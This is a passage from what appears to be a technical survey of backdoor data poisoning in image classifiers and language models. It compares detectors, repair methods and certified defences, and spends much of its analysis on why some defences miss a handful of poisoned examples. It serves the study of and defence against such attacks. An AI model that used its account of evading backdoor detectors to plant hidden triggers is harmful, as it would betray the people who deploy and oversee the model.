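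Tran and colleagues added 250 or 500 falsely labelled images to a CIFAR-10 class of 5,000, with a coloured pixel or small shape as the trigger. The method usually removed all or nearly all of them, and the attack's success rate on the new network was about the same as on a clean one. In one run, 57 of 250 poisoned images remained, but the attack's success rate still fell from 74.2% to 2.0%. The same procedure failed on raw pixels because the trigger was too faint compared with the ordinary variation between images.

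Chen, Carvalho and colleagues (2018), in *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering*, rely on the same assumption. They compress the features of each class to ten dimensions and split them into two groups with k-means, an algorithm that keeps points as close as possible to their group's average. The split always produces two groups, so the defender still has to decide whether one is poison. Clean classes split roughly in half, at worst 70 to 30, so a much smaller group is suspicious. A slower check, which worked better, is to train a new network without one of the groups and use it to classify that group's images. If most of them get a different label, they were probably mislabelled. With 10% to 33% of a class poisoned, the clustering separated poisons from clean digits, road signs and film reviews almost perfectly.

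That check works only if the poisons have false labels, since a new network would predict true ones too. Clean-label poisons can also be hard to separate from clean images in the first place. *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019) describes a test of spectral signatures on classes of 800 images, 100 of them poisoned. The method flagged 135 images per class and in most cases caught no poisons. Picking 135 images at random would have caught about 17, so the poisons must have been unusually close to the class average along the chosen direction. *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021) adds that features can fail to separate when the trigger is subtle, such as a single pixel on CIFAR-10, although Tran and colleagues removed some single-pixel poisons.

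### Five poisons in a class of five thousand

Tran and colleagues also proved a condition under which their method works. Let ε be the poisons' share of the class, and let σ² be an upper limit on the variance of the clean features, and of the poisoned ones, in any direction. The method separates the two groups if the squared distance between their averages is at least

6σ²/ε.

They call the 6 "somewhat arbitrary", and their finite-sample version uses 10. The division by ε matters more, because poisoned examples add to the class's variance only about ε times their squared distance from the clean ones. A few poisoned examples must therefore lie very far away to affect which direction has the most variance.

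| Poisons among 5,000 images | Distance that guarantees success | Distance at which the poisons' direction becomes the widest | Distance at which k-means isolates the poisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 (10%) | 7.7σ | 3.3σ | 2.5σ |
| 250 (5%) | 11σ | 4.6σ | 3.6σ |
| 50 (1%) | 24σ | 10σ | 8.0σ |
| 5 (0.1%) | 77σ | 32σ | 25σ |

The third column assumes that clean features have a standard deviation of σ in their widest direction and hardly vary in the direction of the poisons. The last column gives the distance at which isolating the poisons reduces the total squared distance more than splitting the class in half does. It assumes a bell-shaped class and ignores the compression to ten dimensions.

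Measurements by Tran and colleagues also suggest this. Poisons raised the largest singular value of their bird class, a measure of its spread in the widest direction, from 1,194 to 1,613. If the increase were proportional to the number of poisons, five would have raised it by less than 1%. That is probably too little to change which direction is widest, since the second-largest singular value was about 7% lower.

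The proof requires 77σ, but the method can succeed with much less. In the earlier logistic regression with a faint second coordinate, five poisons at (−3, 1) carried the label of the class centred on (3, 0). They lie six standard deviations from that class's average along its widest direction, further than any of its 25,000 clean members is likely to lie, so spectral signatures would catch all five. If the poisons were at (3, 1), the method would miss them all, because its score measures only the first coordinate and they would differ from the class average only along the second, by 100 standard deviations.

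The proof also guarantees less than it appears to, because its finite-sample version needs on the order of d log n / ε images, where d is the number of features, n is the number of images and ε is the share that is poisoned. With 512 features and a constant of 1, that is about 4.4 million images for five poisons in 5,000 and about 87,000 for a share of 5%, both far more than the class contains.

### What false alarms cost

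Suppose a filter flags all five poisoned images in a dataset of 50,000, along with 1% of the clean ones. It flags about 505 images in total, so any one flagged image has only about a 1% chance of being poisoned.

Discarding all 505 images may still be sensible, because the defender loses only 1% of the data. Khaddaj and colleagues discarded 10% of CIFAR-10 in most of their tests, and accuracy on clean images fell by between 1.6 and 3.1 percentage points. Discarding a tenth as much should reduce accuracy far less. Accuracy might fall more for some kinds of image than others, though, because a filter for unusual images will also remove rare but genuine ones, such as the only photographs of a particular kind of truck. A person could look through 505 images in about an hour, but would spot the poisoned ones only if the trigger or the false label were visible.

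A 1% false-alarm rate is harder to accept in a detector that screens inputs while the model is in use, because the detector would reject one ordinary input in a hundred for as long as the model runs, even if nobody attacks.

Small poison counts also help the defender. If an attacker uses five poisons and a filter has an independent 90% chance of catching each one, it catches all five 59% of the time and misses at most one 92% of the time. With 250 poisons, the same filter misses about 25. That can be enough to implant a backdoor, since Yang, Chen and colleagues often succeeded with 20.

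### Searching the finished model for a small trigger

*Neural Cleanse* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2019) examines the model and needs no access to the training data. It treats each class in turn as a possible target and searches for the smallest pattern that, when added to clean images from all the other classes, makes the model assign them to that class. In a clean model, the pattern usually has to cover a good part of the image, but in a backdoored model, a pattern no larger than the trigger is enough for the target class. The defender therefore looks for a class whose pattern is abnormally small compared with the others.

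This test doesn't depend directly on the number of poisons, so five poisons that implant a strong backdoor should be as easy to detect as five thousand that implant the same one. But it assumes that the trigger is small and works on images of every class, and that most classes are not targets. A model with two classes gives only two trigger sizes to compare, too few to identify an outlier.

*BaDExpert* (Xie, Qi and colleagues, 2023) reports that methods that assume a small trigger often fail when the trigger alters the whole image. *Rethinking the Reverse-engineering of Trojan Triggers* (Wang, Mei and colleagues, 2022) makes a similar point about triggers that change an image's style. Such triggers alter each image differently, so a search for one fixed pattern of pixels can miss them.

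*Model X-ray* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tests Neural Cleanse against seven attacks on four combinations of dataset and network. It reports the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen backdoored model looks more suspicious than a randomly chosen clean one, which is 0.5 for guessing. Neural Cleanse averaged between 0.77 and 0.89, and its results for individual attacks ranged from 0.535 to 0.997. Some of its errors were false alarms, in which it found a small "trigger" in a clean model.

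### How triggered inputs respond to disturbance

A strong trigger overrides the rest of the image, so altering the rest may hardly change the model's prediction. *STRIP* (Gao, Xu and colleagues, 2019) lays other pictures over each incoming image and records the predicted classes. For a clean image, the predictions should vary with the overlay. If they nearly always agree, the image probably contains a trigger.

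The two-sign example shows when STRIP works. In the classifier with the implanted backdoor, the stop score was the first coordinate minus half the second, and a stop sign with the sticker was at (1.5, 4). If an overlay averages two images, laying an ordinary stop sign over it gives (1.5, 2), which scores 0.5, so the classifier answers "stop". Laying a speed-limit sign over it gives (0, 2), which scores −1, so the classifier answers "speed limit". The answer changes with the overlay, as it would for a clean sign, so STRIP does not flag the image. If the score subtracted twice the second coordinate instead of half, the answer would be "speed limit" both times. STRIP therefore detects triggers that are stronger than they need to be, and can miss those that are barely strong enough to change the answer. It also assumes that the trigger works whatever else is in the image.

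SCALE-UP, a detector from 2023, multiplies an image's pixel values and checks whether the predicted class stays the same. IBD-PSC, from 2024, enlarges some of the network's scaling parameters and checks whether its confidence stays high. Both assume that such changes disrupt ordinary predictions but not backdoored ones. In the two-sign classifier, tripling both coordinates triples every score and never changes the predicted class, so SCALE-UP would flag every clean sign. Real networks are not linear, but the closer one comes to behaving this way, the more false alarms SCALE-UP will give.

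Su and colleagues look for the same robustness without triggered inputs. They choose three clean images, which define a plane in the space of possible images, and use the model to classify a 100 × 100 grid of points on that plane. Most of these points lie far outside the triangle formed by the three images. In backdoored models, the target class spread over much of the plane, sometimes 80% to 90%, and the areas around the clean images shrank. Su and colleagues connect this with earlier work by Rajabi and colleagues, who tested how much random noise an image could take before its predicted class changed. By that measure, triggered images were farther from a decision boundary than clean ones.

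This is compatible with the idea that triggered inputs lie near the boundary, because the two claims concern different models. Feng and colleagues describe where a clean network places triggered inputs. Training on the poisons moves the boundary, and inputs that started close to it may end up deep inside the target region. Looking for triggered inputs near the boundary of a model that already has the backdoor would therefore be a mistake.

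*Model X-ray* uses two measures. The better one, the share of the plane that the three images' own classes occupy, had an average AUROC of 0.89 on CIFAR-10 and between 0.94 and 0.98 on the other combinations. It had trouble with WaNet, which warps the image slightly, because those classes' areas grew instead of shrinking. The other measure, which is based on how unevenly the classes divide the plane, failed to detect a blended trigger.

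Su and colleagues normally poisoned 10% of the data. Detection was less reliable at 1%, which they attribute to weaker attacks at the lower rate. With five poisoned examples, the model may assign triggered inputs to the target class by an even smaller margin, at least if the model is simple. In the logistic regression with the faint second coordinate, the triggered point ended with a score of +2 for the target class, while a typical clean example has a margin of 18. A deep network trained until it fits every label confidently could give triggered inputs a larger margin.

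### Poisons that the network learns early

Anti-backdoor learning (ABL), introduced in 2021, assumes that a network learns poisoned examples faster than clean ones. When hundreds of images share a trigger and a label, the network can reduce the loss on all of them by learning one simple rule, usually before it can recognise most of the genuine objects. ABL sets aside the examples whose loss falls fastest and later trains the network to raise its loss on them, which should break the link between the trigger and the target class.

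ABL assumes that a network learns poisoned images before clean ones, which looks doubtful when there are only five poisons. With batches of 128, an epoch of CIFAR-10 takes 391 updates, and at most five of them include a poison. The trigger appears far less often than ordinary blue skies behind airplanes, so the network will probably learn the easiest clean images first. Falsely labelled poisons could even have unusually high losses early on, like any other labelling mistake. ABL would then set aside harmless images and train the network to misclassify them.

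### Fine-tuning and unlearning

Another approach is to repair the model rather than remove the poisoned data. The simplest repair is to fine-tune the model on a small set of trusted images, in the hope of removing the backdoor. This often lowers the attack's success rate, as Xie and colleagues note, but not always by much.

Fine-tuning on clean images can leave a backdoor almost intact in a linear model if the trigger lies in a direction those images don't use. Suppose a defender trains on 2,500 clean images for ten epochs in batches of 128, or 200 steps, with a learning rate of 0.01 and a weight penalty of 0.0005. The clean images don't affect the backdoor weight, and the penalty shrinks it by only 0.0005% per step, or 0.1% in total. Halving it would take about 139,000 steps. Deep networks can lose a backdoor faster, as the language models of Souly and colleagues did.

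More elaborate repairs are designed to disturb the backdoor. Neural attention distillation (NAD) fine-tunes one copy of the model, then trains the original to attend to the same parts of each image as the copy. FT-SAM perturbs the weights during fine-tuning so the model can't return to a solution that depends on a few sensitive neurons.

Unlearning trains the model against the backdoor itself, so the defender first needs the trigger or examples that contain it. Wang, Yao and colleagues reconstruct the trigger, while ABL uses training examples it has set aside as suspect. If the reconstruction is wrong or those examples are harmless, the defender trains the model against the wrong target.

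In *BaDExpert*, Xie and colleagues use the backdoor's persistence to detect triggered inputs. They gently fine-tuned backdoored models on a few clean images with deliberately wrong labels. The models soon lost the ability to classify ordinary images, but the trigger still worked. The defender compares the answers of this damaged copy with those of the original model. If the copy confidently predicts the same class as the original, the input probably contains a trigger, because the copy can no longer classify ordinary images correctly. If a second copy, fine-tuned on correct labels, gives a different answer from the original, that is further evidence of a trigger. Against WaNet on CIFAR-10, the method caught more than 97% of triggered images and flagged fewer than 1% of clean ones.

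The same result held for many attacks, datasets and network types. It suggests that a backdoor often depends on different weights from ordinary classification, which fits the explanations based on unused directions and spare capacity. A backdoor that relied on the same features as the clean task would be harder to isolate this way.

### A trigger may be just another feature

All these methods rely on backdoors having some distinctive feature. Khaddaj and colleagues argue that they need not have one. They pasted computer-generated hats onto some of the cat photographs in ImageNet and left the labels alone. A model trained on these images tended to classify other things as cats when they added a hat. Someone could assemble the same dataset innocently, because people like to photograph cats in hats. A detector that uses only the data must return the same result in both cases, so it is wrong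 in one of them.

Their second example needs no tampering. An ordinary ImageNet model will often call a picture a tennis ball once someone adds a small tennis ball to it. On CIFAR-10, antlers do the same for the class "deer". By most definitions these are backdoors, although nobody put them there. Similarly, *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) reports that activation clustering could not tell sets of images containing such natural triggers from wholly clean sets, and that many clean sets looked more suspicious.

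The argument is sound, but it rules out only a detector that works for every possible trigger without assumptions. A detector could still work for the triggers attackers actually use. The argument also applies only when the defender has just the data. A defender who also had records of who supplied each image could distinguish planted hats from natural ones. And a defender who cares only about how the model behaves may want to remove a natural shortcut anyway.

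Khaddaj and colleagues use the argument to group earlier defences by their assumptions: that poisoned examples separate from clean ones in feature space, that the trigger has a certain size or shape, or that poisoned examples don't help the model classify clean images. An attacker who knows which assumption a defender relies on can often violate it. In 2018, Chen, Carvalho and colleagues saw no obvious way around activation clustering. In 2023, Khaddaj and colleagues cited attacks that succeed by violating the assumption that poisoned and clean examples separate in feature space.

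### Looking for the strongest feature

Khaddaj and colleagues instead assume that the trigger is the strongest feature in the dataset. They define a feature as any yes-or-no property of an input, such as "contains a red square". They train many models on random subsets of the data and measure the average margin on images with the feature. The feature's strength at k is how much that margin increases when the number of other images with the feature in the subset rises from k to k + 1. For the assumption to hold, the trigger must be stronger, by at least some amount δ, than any other feature shared by the same number of training images.

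This makes detection depend on the attack's success. The margin for the attacker's label is low without any poisoned examples and high with all of them, so it must rise steeply somewhere in between. If another feature is stronger, an attacker could use that one instead.

Nobody can measure every possible feature separately, so Khaddaj and colleagues use *datamodels*. A datamodel predicts the margin on one image by adding up a weight for each training image in the subset. Poisons should have large positive weights for one another. The method therefore looks for a group of images that raise one another's margins much more than the rest of the data does. Let p be the number of poisons, n the number of training images and e the average squared error of the datamodels. If

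δ > 2pC √e n^(1/4),

for some unspecified constant C, they prove that the highest-scoring group of size p consists of exactly the poisons.

Finding that group exactly is computationally intractable, and p is unknown, so the defence tries several sizes and runs an approximate search from 1,000 random starts for each. It gives the highest scores to the images that the searches select most often, removes the top-scoring 10%, and retrains the model on the rest.

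The tests used CIFAR-10 and a small network, ResNet-9, with 100,000 models trained for each attack. The table gives accuracy on triggered images, measured against their true labels, so high accuracy means the backdoor failed. Accuracy on clean images was about 87% without a defence. Inverse self-paced learning, a method from 2021, assumes that poisons don't improve accuracy on clean examples.

| Attack and poison rate | No defence | Activation clustering | Spectral signatures | Inverse self-paced learning | Strongest feature |
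|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| False labels, first attack, 1.5% | 19.9% | 19.7% | 31.0% | 86.2% | 85.1% |
| False labels, first attack, 5% | 12.9% | 12.9% | 13.6% | 85.8% | 83.1% |
| False labels, second attack, 1.5% | 49.6% | 48.9% | 78.2% | 85.6% | 84.1% |
| False labels, second attack, 5% | 10.7% | 10.8% | 13.3% | 85.2% | 83.7% |
| True labels, 1.5% | 75.6% | 82.8% | 85.4% | 85.9% | 83.7% |
| True labels, 5% | 41.9% | 51.1% | 85.6% | 86.1% | 84.8% |
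| True labels, simpler version, 5% | 71.7% | 73.3% | 82.7% | 82.3% | 84.0% |
| True labels, simpler version, 10% | 52.1% | 56.8% | 71.9% | 71.3% | 84.7% |

The strongest-feature method never fell below 83%, although inverse self-paced learning did slightly better in the first six rows. Activation clustering hardly helped against false labels, although its results in 2018 were near-perfect. A shortage of poisoned images can't explain this, because at a poisoning rate of 1.5% there were 750 of them, about 13% of the images with the target label, and Chen, Carvalho and colleagues had tested shares in that range.

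The assumption failed in one case, the first attack with 5% of the data poisoned. Models trained on half the data still saw about 1,250 poisoned images. At that number, adding more made no difference, so the backdoor's measured strength was close to zero. Khaddaj and colleagues had to train models on 30% of the data to detect its strength, and they removed 20% of the images instead of 10%.

### Could this method find five poisons?

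The lowest count in these tests was 750, so they don't directly show whether the method would work with only five poisons, but some obstacles are predictable. The method measures the margin on a poison only in models that didn't train on it, so at most four other poisons can be present. A random half of the data contains two of those four on average, and all four in only one model in 16. If the backdoor needs five poisons, it never appears in these models. If one is enough, the margin may already have levelled off at two, as it did with 1,250 poisons. The method therefore detects a strong feature only if the third poison or so clearly changes the margin, though a defender could repeat the measurement with subsets of other sizes.

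Noise should be less of a problem. With 100,000 models, the estimated effect of one image on another has a standard error of about 0.009 standard deviations of the margin, so an effect of 0.1 standard deviations would stand out even among the 2.5 billion pairs of images.

Natural groups of images are a more serious problem for the guarantee, which requires the backdoor to be the strongest feature of all. Any five images count as sharing a feature under the definition, and there are about 2.6 × 10²¹ ways to choose five from 50,000. If five near-identical photographs of the same unusual car supported one another as strongly as five poisons do, the guarantee would fail. The practical method could still work because it removes 5,000 images. Up to 999 stronger groups of five could rank above the poisons, and the method would still remove the poisons.

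So the method might work on five poisons, but it would require training 100,000 networks and losing a tenth of the data. The training requirement alone makes it infeasible for a large model.

### Defence tests with five poisons

Feng and colleagues tested six defences against their own attack, which by default uses five poisoned images in CIFAR-10. ABL, FT-SAM and NAD all left the attack's success rate above 85%, even when they reduced accuracy on clean images. Two detectors that screen inputs, IBD-PSC and Beatrix, typically caught fewer than 10% of triggered images. Beatrix checks whether the correlations between an input's features are normal for its predicted class.

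SCALE-UP caught more of the triggered images. Feng and colleagues discount this result because the detector is aggressively tuned and, they argue, loses much of its power at realistic, much lower poison rates. The objection makes more sense if it refers to how rarely triggered inputs occur in use, since their experiments already poison only 0.01% of the training data and SCALE-UP doesn't use that data. Suppose a detector catches 80% of triggered images and wrongly flags 20% of clean ones. If half of the test images carry the trigger, 80% of its alarms are correct, but if only one in a thousand does, 0.4% are correct.

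Feng and colleagues attribute the attack's resistance to the way it reshapes the network's feature space, but they didn't test that explanation. One would expect the same results for ABL and the fine-tuning methods from any backdoor with five poisons and a rarely used direction. In their defence study, they didn't run an older attack through the same defences at the same poisoning rate, so they can't separate the effect of this trigger from that of the small number of poisons.

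It also leaves out spectral signatures and activation clustering, although the attack is designed to give all triggered images nearly the same features. A method that looks for tight clusters, instead of directions in which features vary widely, might detect five training images with such similar features. It would have to distinguish them from the near-duplicates that large image collections usually contain.

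Other researchers have mostly tested defences at much higher poisoning rates. *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025) applies spectral signatures to models that process program code. Every attack it tested succeeded 100% of the time with as little as 1% of the data poisoned, but even that is a hundred times the rate Feng and colleagues tested.

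## What can be guaranteed against a small number of poisons

A defence can limit what poisons do without finding them. The limit is usually a *certificate*, a proof that no attacker who alters fewer than a certain number of training examples can change the model's answer to a given input. *Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) introduced the best-known way to produce one. Its certificates hold whichever examples the attacker adds or removes, as long as there are fewer than that number.

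### One vote for each part of the data

The defender splits the training set into disjoint parts, trains a separate network on each, and has the networks vote on every new input. A fixed rule assigns each example to a part based only on the example itself. For images, Levine and Feizi add up the pixel values, divide by the number of parts, and use the remainder to choose the part. An image that an attacker adds therefore lands in one part and can't move other images between parts. At worst, it gives the attacker control of one network and leaves the others unchanged.

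Suppose the winning class leads the runner-up by 50 votes. Each poison can switch at most one network's vote from the winner to the runner-up, which cuts the lead by two. After 24 poisons the lead is still at least 2. After 25 the classes may be tied, and since ties go to the class with the lower number, the answer stays the same only if the original winner has the lower number. In general, k added examples can't change the answer if the lead is more than 2k.

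An altered image counts as two changes, because the new version may belong in a different part from the old one and the attacker may then control two networks. The winning label must lead by more than 10 votes to survive five added images, and by more than 20 to survive five altered ones.

More parts allow larger leads, but each network trains on less data. The table gives the results on CIFAR-10. The last column gives the number of changes that half of all test images can withstand and still be classified correctly.

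| Parts | Images per part | Accuracy of one network | Accuracy of the vote | Changes withstood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1,000 | 56.39% | 70.16% | 9 |
| 250 | 200 | 35.17% | 55.65% | 5 |
| 1,000 | 50 | 23.20% | 44.52% | none |

A guarantee against nine changes covers five added images but only four altered ones. An ordinary network classifies about 90% of CIFAR-10 correctly, so even this modest guarantee lowers accuracy by some 20 percentage points. It adds little computing time, since training all 250 small networks took about two and a half hours on one GPU. The method does much better on easier tasks. With MNIST digits split into 1,200 parts of 50 images, the vote was 95.85% accurate, and the predictions for half of the test images withstood 448 changes to the training data.

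Existing guarantees may be hard to improve much. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) proposes that if even the best learner needs n clean examples to classify an input correctly, a dataset of N examples can tolerate at most on the order of N/n poisons. For an input that takes 1,000 of the 50,000 CIFAR-10 images to learn, the limit would be about 50 poisons. Partitioning the data comes close to this limit if each part is just large enough to learn from.

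A fixed number of poisons becomes easier to resist as the dataset grows. *Learning and Certification under Instance-targeted Poisoning* (2021) proves that learners who keep their random choices secret can resist targeted poisoning if the number of poisons grows more slowly than the data. They can train on a random subset, which will probably contain no poisons. If five of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images are poisoned, a random subset of 1,000 has about a 90% chance of containing none of them.

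### What the certificate guarantees for a triggered input

A certificate covers only the exact input the networks receive, so a stop sign with a sticker needs its own. Suppose 180 of 250 networks classify a clean stop sign as "stop" and 60 as "speed limit". That lead of 120 survives at least 59 changes. With the sticker, the vote might be 128 to 120, a lead of only 8. It would survive three changes, or four if ties go to "stop". Five added images could reverse it.

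If the lead is large enough, the certificate guarantees that the networks give the stickered sign the same answer they would have given after training on clean data. That answer may not be "stop", because the sticker could also confuse networks trained on clean data. The defender doesn't have to know which inputs carry a trigger or which examples are poisoned, because a large enough lead means that no small number of additions or removals can change the answer, and that includes removing the poisons.

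Levine and Feizi measured their certified figures on clean test images, so we can't infer from them how many triggered images a certificate would cover. That number may depend on how the trigger works. If the trigger moves images close to the boundary between two classes, as Feng and colleagues intend, clean networks will probably disagree about them, and the winning class will have only a small lead. If it moves them parallel to the boundary, in a direction along which clean data hardly vary, clean networks may vote as they would without the trigger, and the certificate would be about as strong as for an ordinary image.

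A certificate that guarantees the answer "stop" has to cover the sticker as well as the training data. *Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy* (2026) requires the answer to stay the same if an attacker makes up to a set number of changes to the training data and also moves the test input by up to a set distance. The method combines random noise on test images with either partitioning or noisy training. It then bounds the attacker's total effect using results from differential privacy, a theory of how much one record can affect a program's output.

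As a simple example, suppose the attacker can shrink the probability of any outcome by at most a factor F, and the noisy classifier outputs "stop" 90% of the time and "speed limit" 10%. "Stop" keeps its majority as long as F is below 1.8. The paper demonstrates such guarantees on MNIST and CIFAR-10. They work best against faint triggers, because a bright sticker usually changes an image by more than the guarantee allows.

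### When attackers can change only the labels

Guarantees are much stronger if the defender can trust the images and only the labels may be poisoned. For this case, Levine and Feizi train a feature extractor on all the images without their labels, so each voting network needs labels only for its own part of the data. With CIFAR-10 split into 1,000 parts, the vote was 89.02% accurate and half of the test images were certified against 392 changed labels. Jha and colleagues changed only 300 labels to implant a backdoor that worked 95.3% of the time in an undefended network, but each image carrying the trigger would need its own certificate.

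Both versions of the method assume that a single poison captures a whole network. Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues (2026), in *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning*, instead calculate how many labels must be changed to capture one. They use extremely wide networks, which behave like simpler methods that compare a test image with each training image. In a sufficiently regularised support vector machine of this kind, every training example receives the same weight, so the score is a sum of the test image's similarities to the training images, each counted towards the class on that training image's label. Here, training examples do act as votes, and with two classes an attacker can change the fewest labels by relabelling the most influential examples first.

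With a related regression method on CIFAR-10, splitting the data into ten parts gave a certified median of 219 changed labels, while 1,000 parts gave only 173. A single support vector machine trained on the whole dataset kept some certified accuracy up to 1,000 changed labels, so splitting the data can weaken a learner that is already robust. Mohgaonkar and colleagues' advance is that they need far fewer networks than Levine and Feizi. Their median of 219 is still lower than Levine and Feizi's 392, even though they include only correctly classified images, which raises the median.

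Exact guarantees are hard to compute for most learners. *On Robustness of Linear Classifiers to Targeted Data Poisoning* (2025) proves that finding the smallest successful attack on a linear classifier is NP-complete, and computes upper and lower bounds instead. *Abstract Gradient Training* (2025) bounds the parameters that training on poisoned data could reach. Mohgaonkar and colleagues report that bounds of this type can become useless within a few training steps, especially with more than two classes.

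### Why 250 documents are harder than five images

Souly and colleagues backdoored language models with 250 documents. A vote among separately trained models is guaranteed to withstand that many only if the winning answer leads by more than 500 votes. This takes at least 501 models, and with exactly 501 they must all agree. The largest model in the study had 13 billion parameters and trained on 260 billion tokens. Splitting those tokens among 501 models leaves each with about 519 million, which at 20 tokens per parameter suits a model of 26 million parameters. Models that small would write poorly and would seldom all agree on the next word. Training more of them would remove the need for unanimity but leave each with even less text.

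Certificates are more practical for fine-tuning, because every voter can start from the same pretrained model. In *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation*, Ghitu and Wicker (2026) split 50,000 examples of tool use into 500 parts and fine-tuned a model with a billion parameters on each. Together the models chose the right tool 67% of the time, up from 40% for the model before fine-tuning. In the median test case, an attacker would have to make at least 249 changes to get a different tool call. Souly and colleagues needed only 50 to 90 poisons to backdoor GPT-3.5-turbo through fine-tuning.

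Running the 500 models one after another on a single GPU took 150 seconds per response, compared with 0.3 seconds for one model. Fine-tuning only the last three layers made this about six times faster but reduced accuracy to 54% and the median to 163 changes. The certificate also doesn't cover poison in the pretraining data, which would affect all 500 models at once.

Longer answers are harder to certify, because altering one word can alter everything after it. In tests that split a dataset of human preferences into 20 parts, plain voting certified only about the first six tokens against one change to the data, and on average less than one token against nine changes. Adding a second round of voting between the two leading candidates raised the first figure to about eight tokens.

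Splitting the data may help even when it guarantees nothing. Ghitu and Wicker poisoned 10% of the preference data, which put poison in every part, yet in one test the vote cut the attack's success from 48.9% to 5.7%. We would expect this if the number of poisons matters more than their share, since each part had the same share as the full dataset but only a twentieth as many poisons. Each model may also have learned less of everything, including the backdoor, because it trained on less data.

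The same reasoning could be tested cheaply in pretraining by training three models, each on a separate third of the data. Each model would see about 83 of the 250 poisoned documents, and 100 were too few to implant a backdoor at every model size that Souly and colleagues tested. An attacker could respond by planting 750 documents.

### Training that cannot fit the poison

Manoj and Blum ask when training itself might reveal a backdoor. Suppose a linear classifier can separate the clean data with every example at least a distance γ from the boundary. The learner looks for weights of length at most 1/γ that give every training example a score of at least 1 on the correct side. Such weights exist for clean data, but they limit the effect of a short trigger, since adding a pattern of length γ changes the score by at most 1.

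In the two-sign picture, the signs lie 1.5 from the boundary, so the weights can be at most 0.67 long. Suppose a sticker adds 1.5 to the second coordinate and an attacker relabels a stickered stop sign as a speed limit. Fitting both this sign and the clean ones would take weights about 1.49 long. That exceeds the limit, so the learner can't find a solution, which shows that something is wrong with the data.

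One poison is enough here only because all the stop signs sit at the same point. Real images differ, and a classifier could fit a few poisons by misjudging their unaltered originals, which needn't be in the training set. The theorem therefore requires enough clean examples to fix the scores of nearly all clean inputs and enough poisons to do the same for triggered ones, at which point the two demands conflict. The number of poisons is of the order of

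(R²/γ² + log(1/δ)) / ε²,

where R is the length of the longest clean example, ε is the backdoor's failure rate and δ is the chance of an unlucky draw. If R is ten times γ and ε is 0.1, this is about 10,000, so five poisons could easily go unnoticed. Training would also fail on a dataset with a few honest labelling errors, because the theorem assumes that the clean data fit perfectly.

Another of their results works better when there are few poisons. It assumes that the learner has a list of every trigger an attacker might use, and that no trigger changes an input's correct label. The learner uses a form of adversarial training to minimise the *worst-case error*, the share of training examples that the classifier gets wrong under at least one trigger on the list. If much of the data is poisoned, this error stays high and the learner rejects the dataset.

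If only five of 50,000 examples are poisoned, the correct classifier's worst-case error is 0.01%, and the learner accepts the dataset. The poisons go undetected but do little harm, because a classifier with such a low worst-case error, given enough clean data, resists every trigger on the list for nearly all new inputs. In trials on MNIST, the worst-case training error rose with the share of poison, and classifiers with a low worst-case training error were robust to the backdoor.

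Under these assumptions, filtering out poisons and learning robustly are nearly the same problem. Suppose at most a third of the data is poisoned, and a filter keeps almost all the clean examples and leaves a set on which some classifier has a low worst-case error. Adversarial training on that set then gives a robust classifier. Conversely, a method that learns robustly with up to a third of the data poisoned can be turned into a filter for data with up to a sixth poisoned. The filter needn't catch every poison, and with five poisons in 50,000 examples it could leave them all in.

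Ordinary training lacks this protection because it rewards a network for fitting each poison's label. Adversarial training requires the defender to guess the possible triggers in advance, and minimising the worst-case error can be computationally intractable.

### Rare examples look like poison

Methods that limit the influence of a few poisons also limit the influence of a few genuine examples. Suppose a dataset contains twenty photographs of a reindeer warning sign, and the defender splits the dataset into 250 parts and trains a network on each. At least 230 of the networks will be trained without any photographs of that sign, so they will vote for whichever sign looks most similar.

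This matters because rare types of example can be common when taken together. *Does Learning Require Memorization?* (2019) models each class as a mixture of many types, some of which appear only once in the training data. A learner can't distinguish a lone example of a type that will recur from an outlier, so memorising all such examples may work best, even though some are mislabelled. The survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025) also assumes that learners can't reliably distinguish atypical examples from noise.

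A formula from Granziol (2026), in *Safety-Efficacy Trade Off*, makes the conflict precise. It concerns kernel ridge regression, which predicts from weighted similarities to the training examples. If m nearly identical poisons dominate the prediction for a triggered input, they move its score by a fraction

m / (Nλ + m)

of the largest shift they could cause, where λ is the regularisation strength and an example's similarity to itself is 1. Nothing in the formula depends on whether the label is false. It should therefore describe a tight group of m genuine examples equally well, if they resemble nothing else in the data. The table gives the fraction for 50,000 training examples.

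| Regularisation λ | Group of 5 | Group of 50 | Group of 5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 50% | 91% | 99.9% |
| 0.001 | 9% | 50% | 99% |
| 0.01 | 1% | 9% | 91% |

A setting that removes nearly all the influence of five poisoned examples does the same to five photographs of a rare sign, while barely changing the influence of a large group of examples. Average accuracy would hardly fall, so the loss on the rare sign would be easy to miss.

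Granziol also studies a penalty on how sharply the loss changes with the input, and proves that in kernel regression a stronger penalty always worsens the fit to the training data. The paper concludes that no defence can eliminate poisoning without a similar sacrifice, a much broader claim than a proof about one penalty supports. In a deep network with 2% of the data poisoned, strengthening the penalty cut the attack's success rate from 82.10% to 6.63%, but also cut accuracy from 80.85% to 75.17%. Training five times as long raised accuracy to 79.05% and the attack's success rate to 70.68%.

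Those experiments didn't measure rare examples separately. *Like Oil and Water* (Panaitescu-Liess, Huang and colleagues, 2025) measured them using EPIc, a defence that removes training images whose gradients are unlike the others. In one test, models learned to recognise blond hair in photographs of faces, with blond men as the rare group and 1% of the data poisoned. EPIc stopped the backdoor, but accuracy on the worst-served group was 40.5%, compared with 54.8% when the researchers shielded rare images from removal. Overall accuracy was about 94% either way. On a smaller dataset of birds, the losses were 3.2 to 6.7 points, which could be chance given how much results varied across the three runs of each experiment.

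Methods that help rare groups can also strengthen a backdoor. Some of these methods give extra weight to images that a first model misclassifies. On the face data, one of them raised the backdoor's success rate to 97.7%, compared with 0.3% when the researchers kept the poisons from receiving extra weight.

Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, poisons made by mislabelling examples from the easiest group nearly always have a higher loss than genuine rare examples. Methods that boost high-loss examples would therefore boost the poisons too, while a filter that removes examples in order of loss, highest first, would remove the poisons before the rare examples. But the proof requires losses to vary little within each group, and in the experiments EPIc removed poisons and the rarest images at similar rates.

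### Controlling suppliers and checking labels

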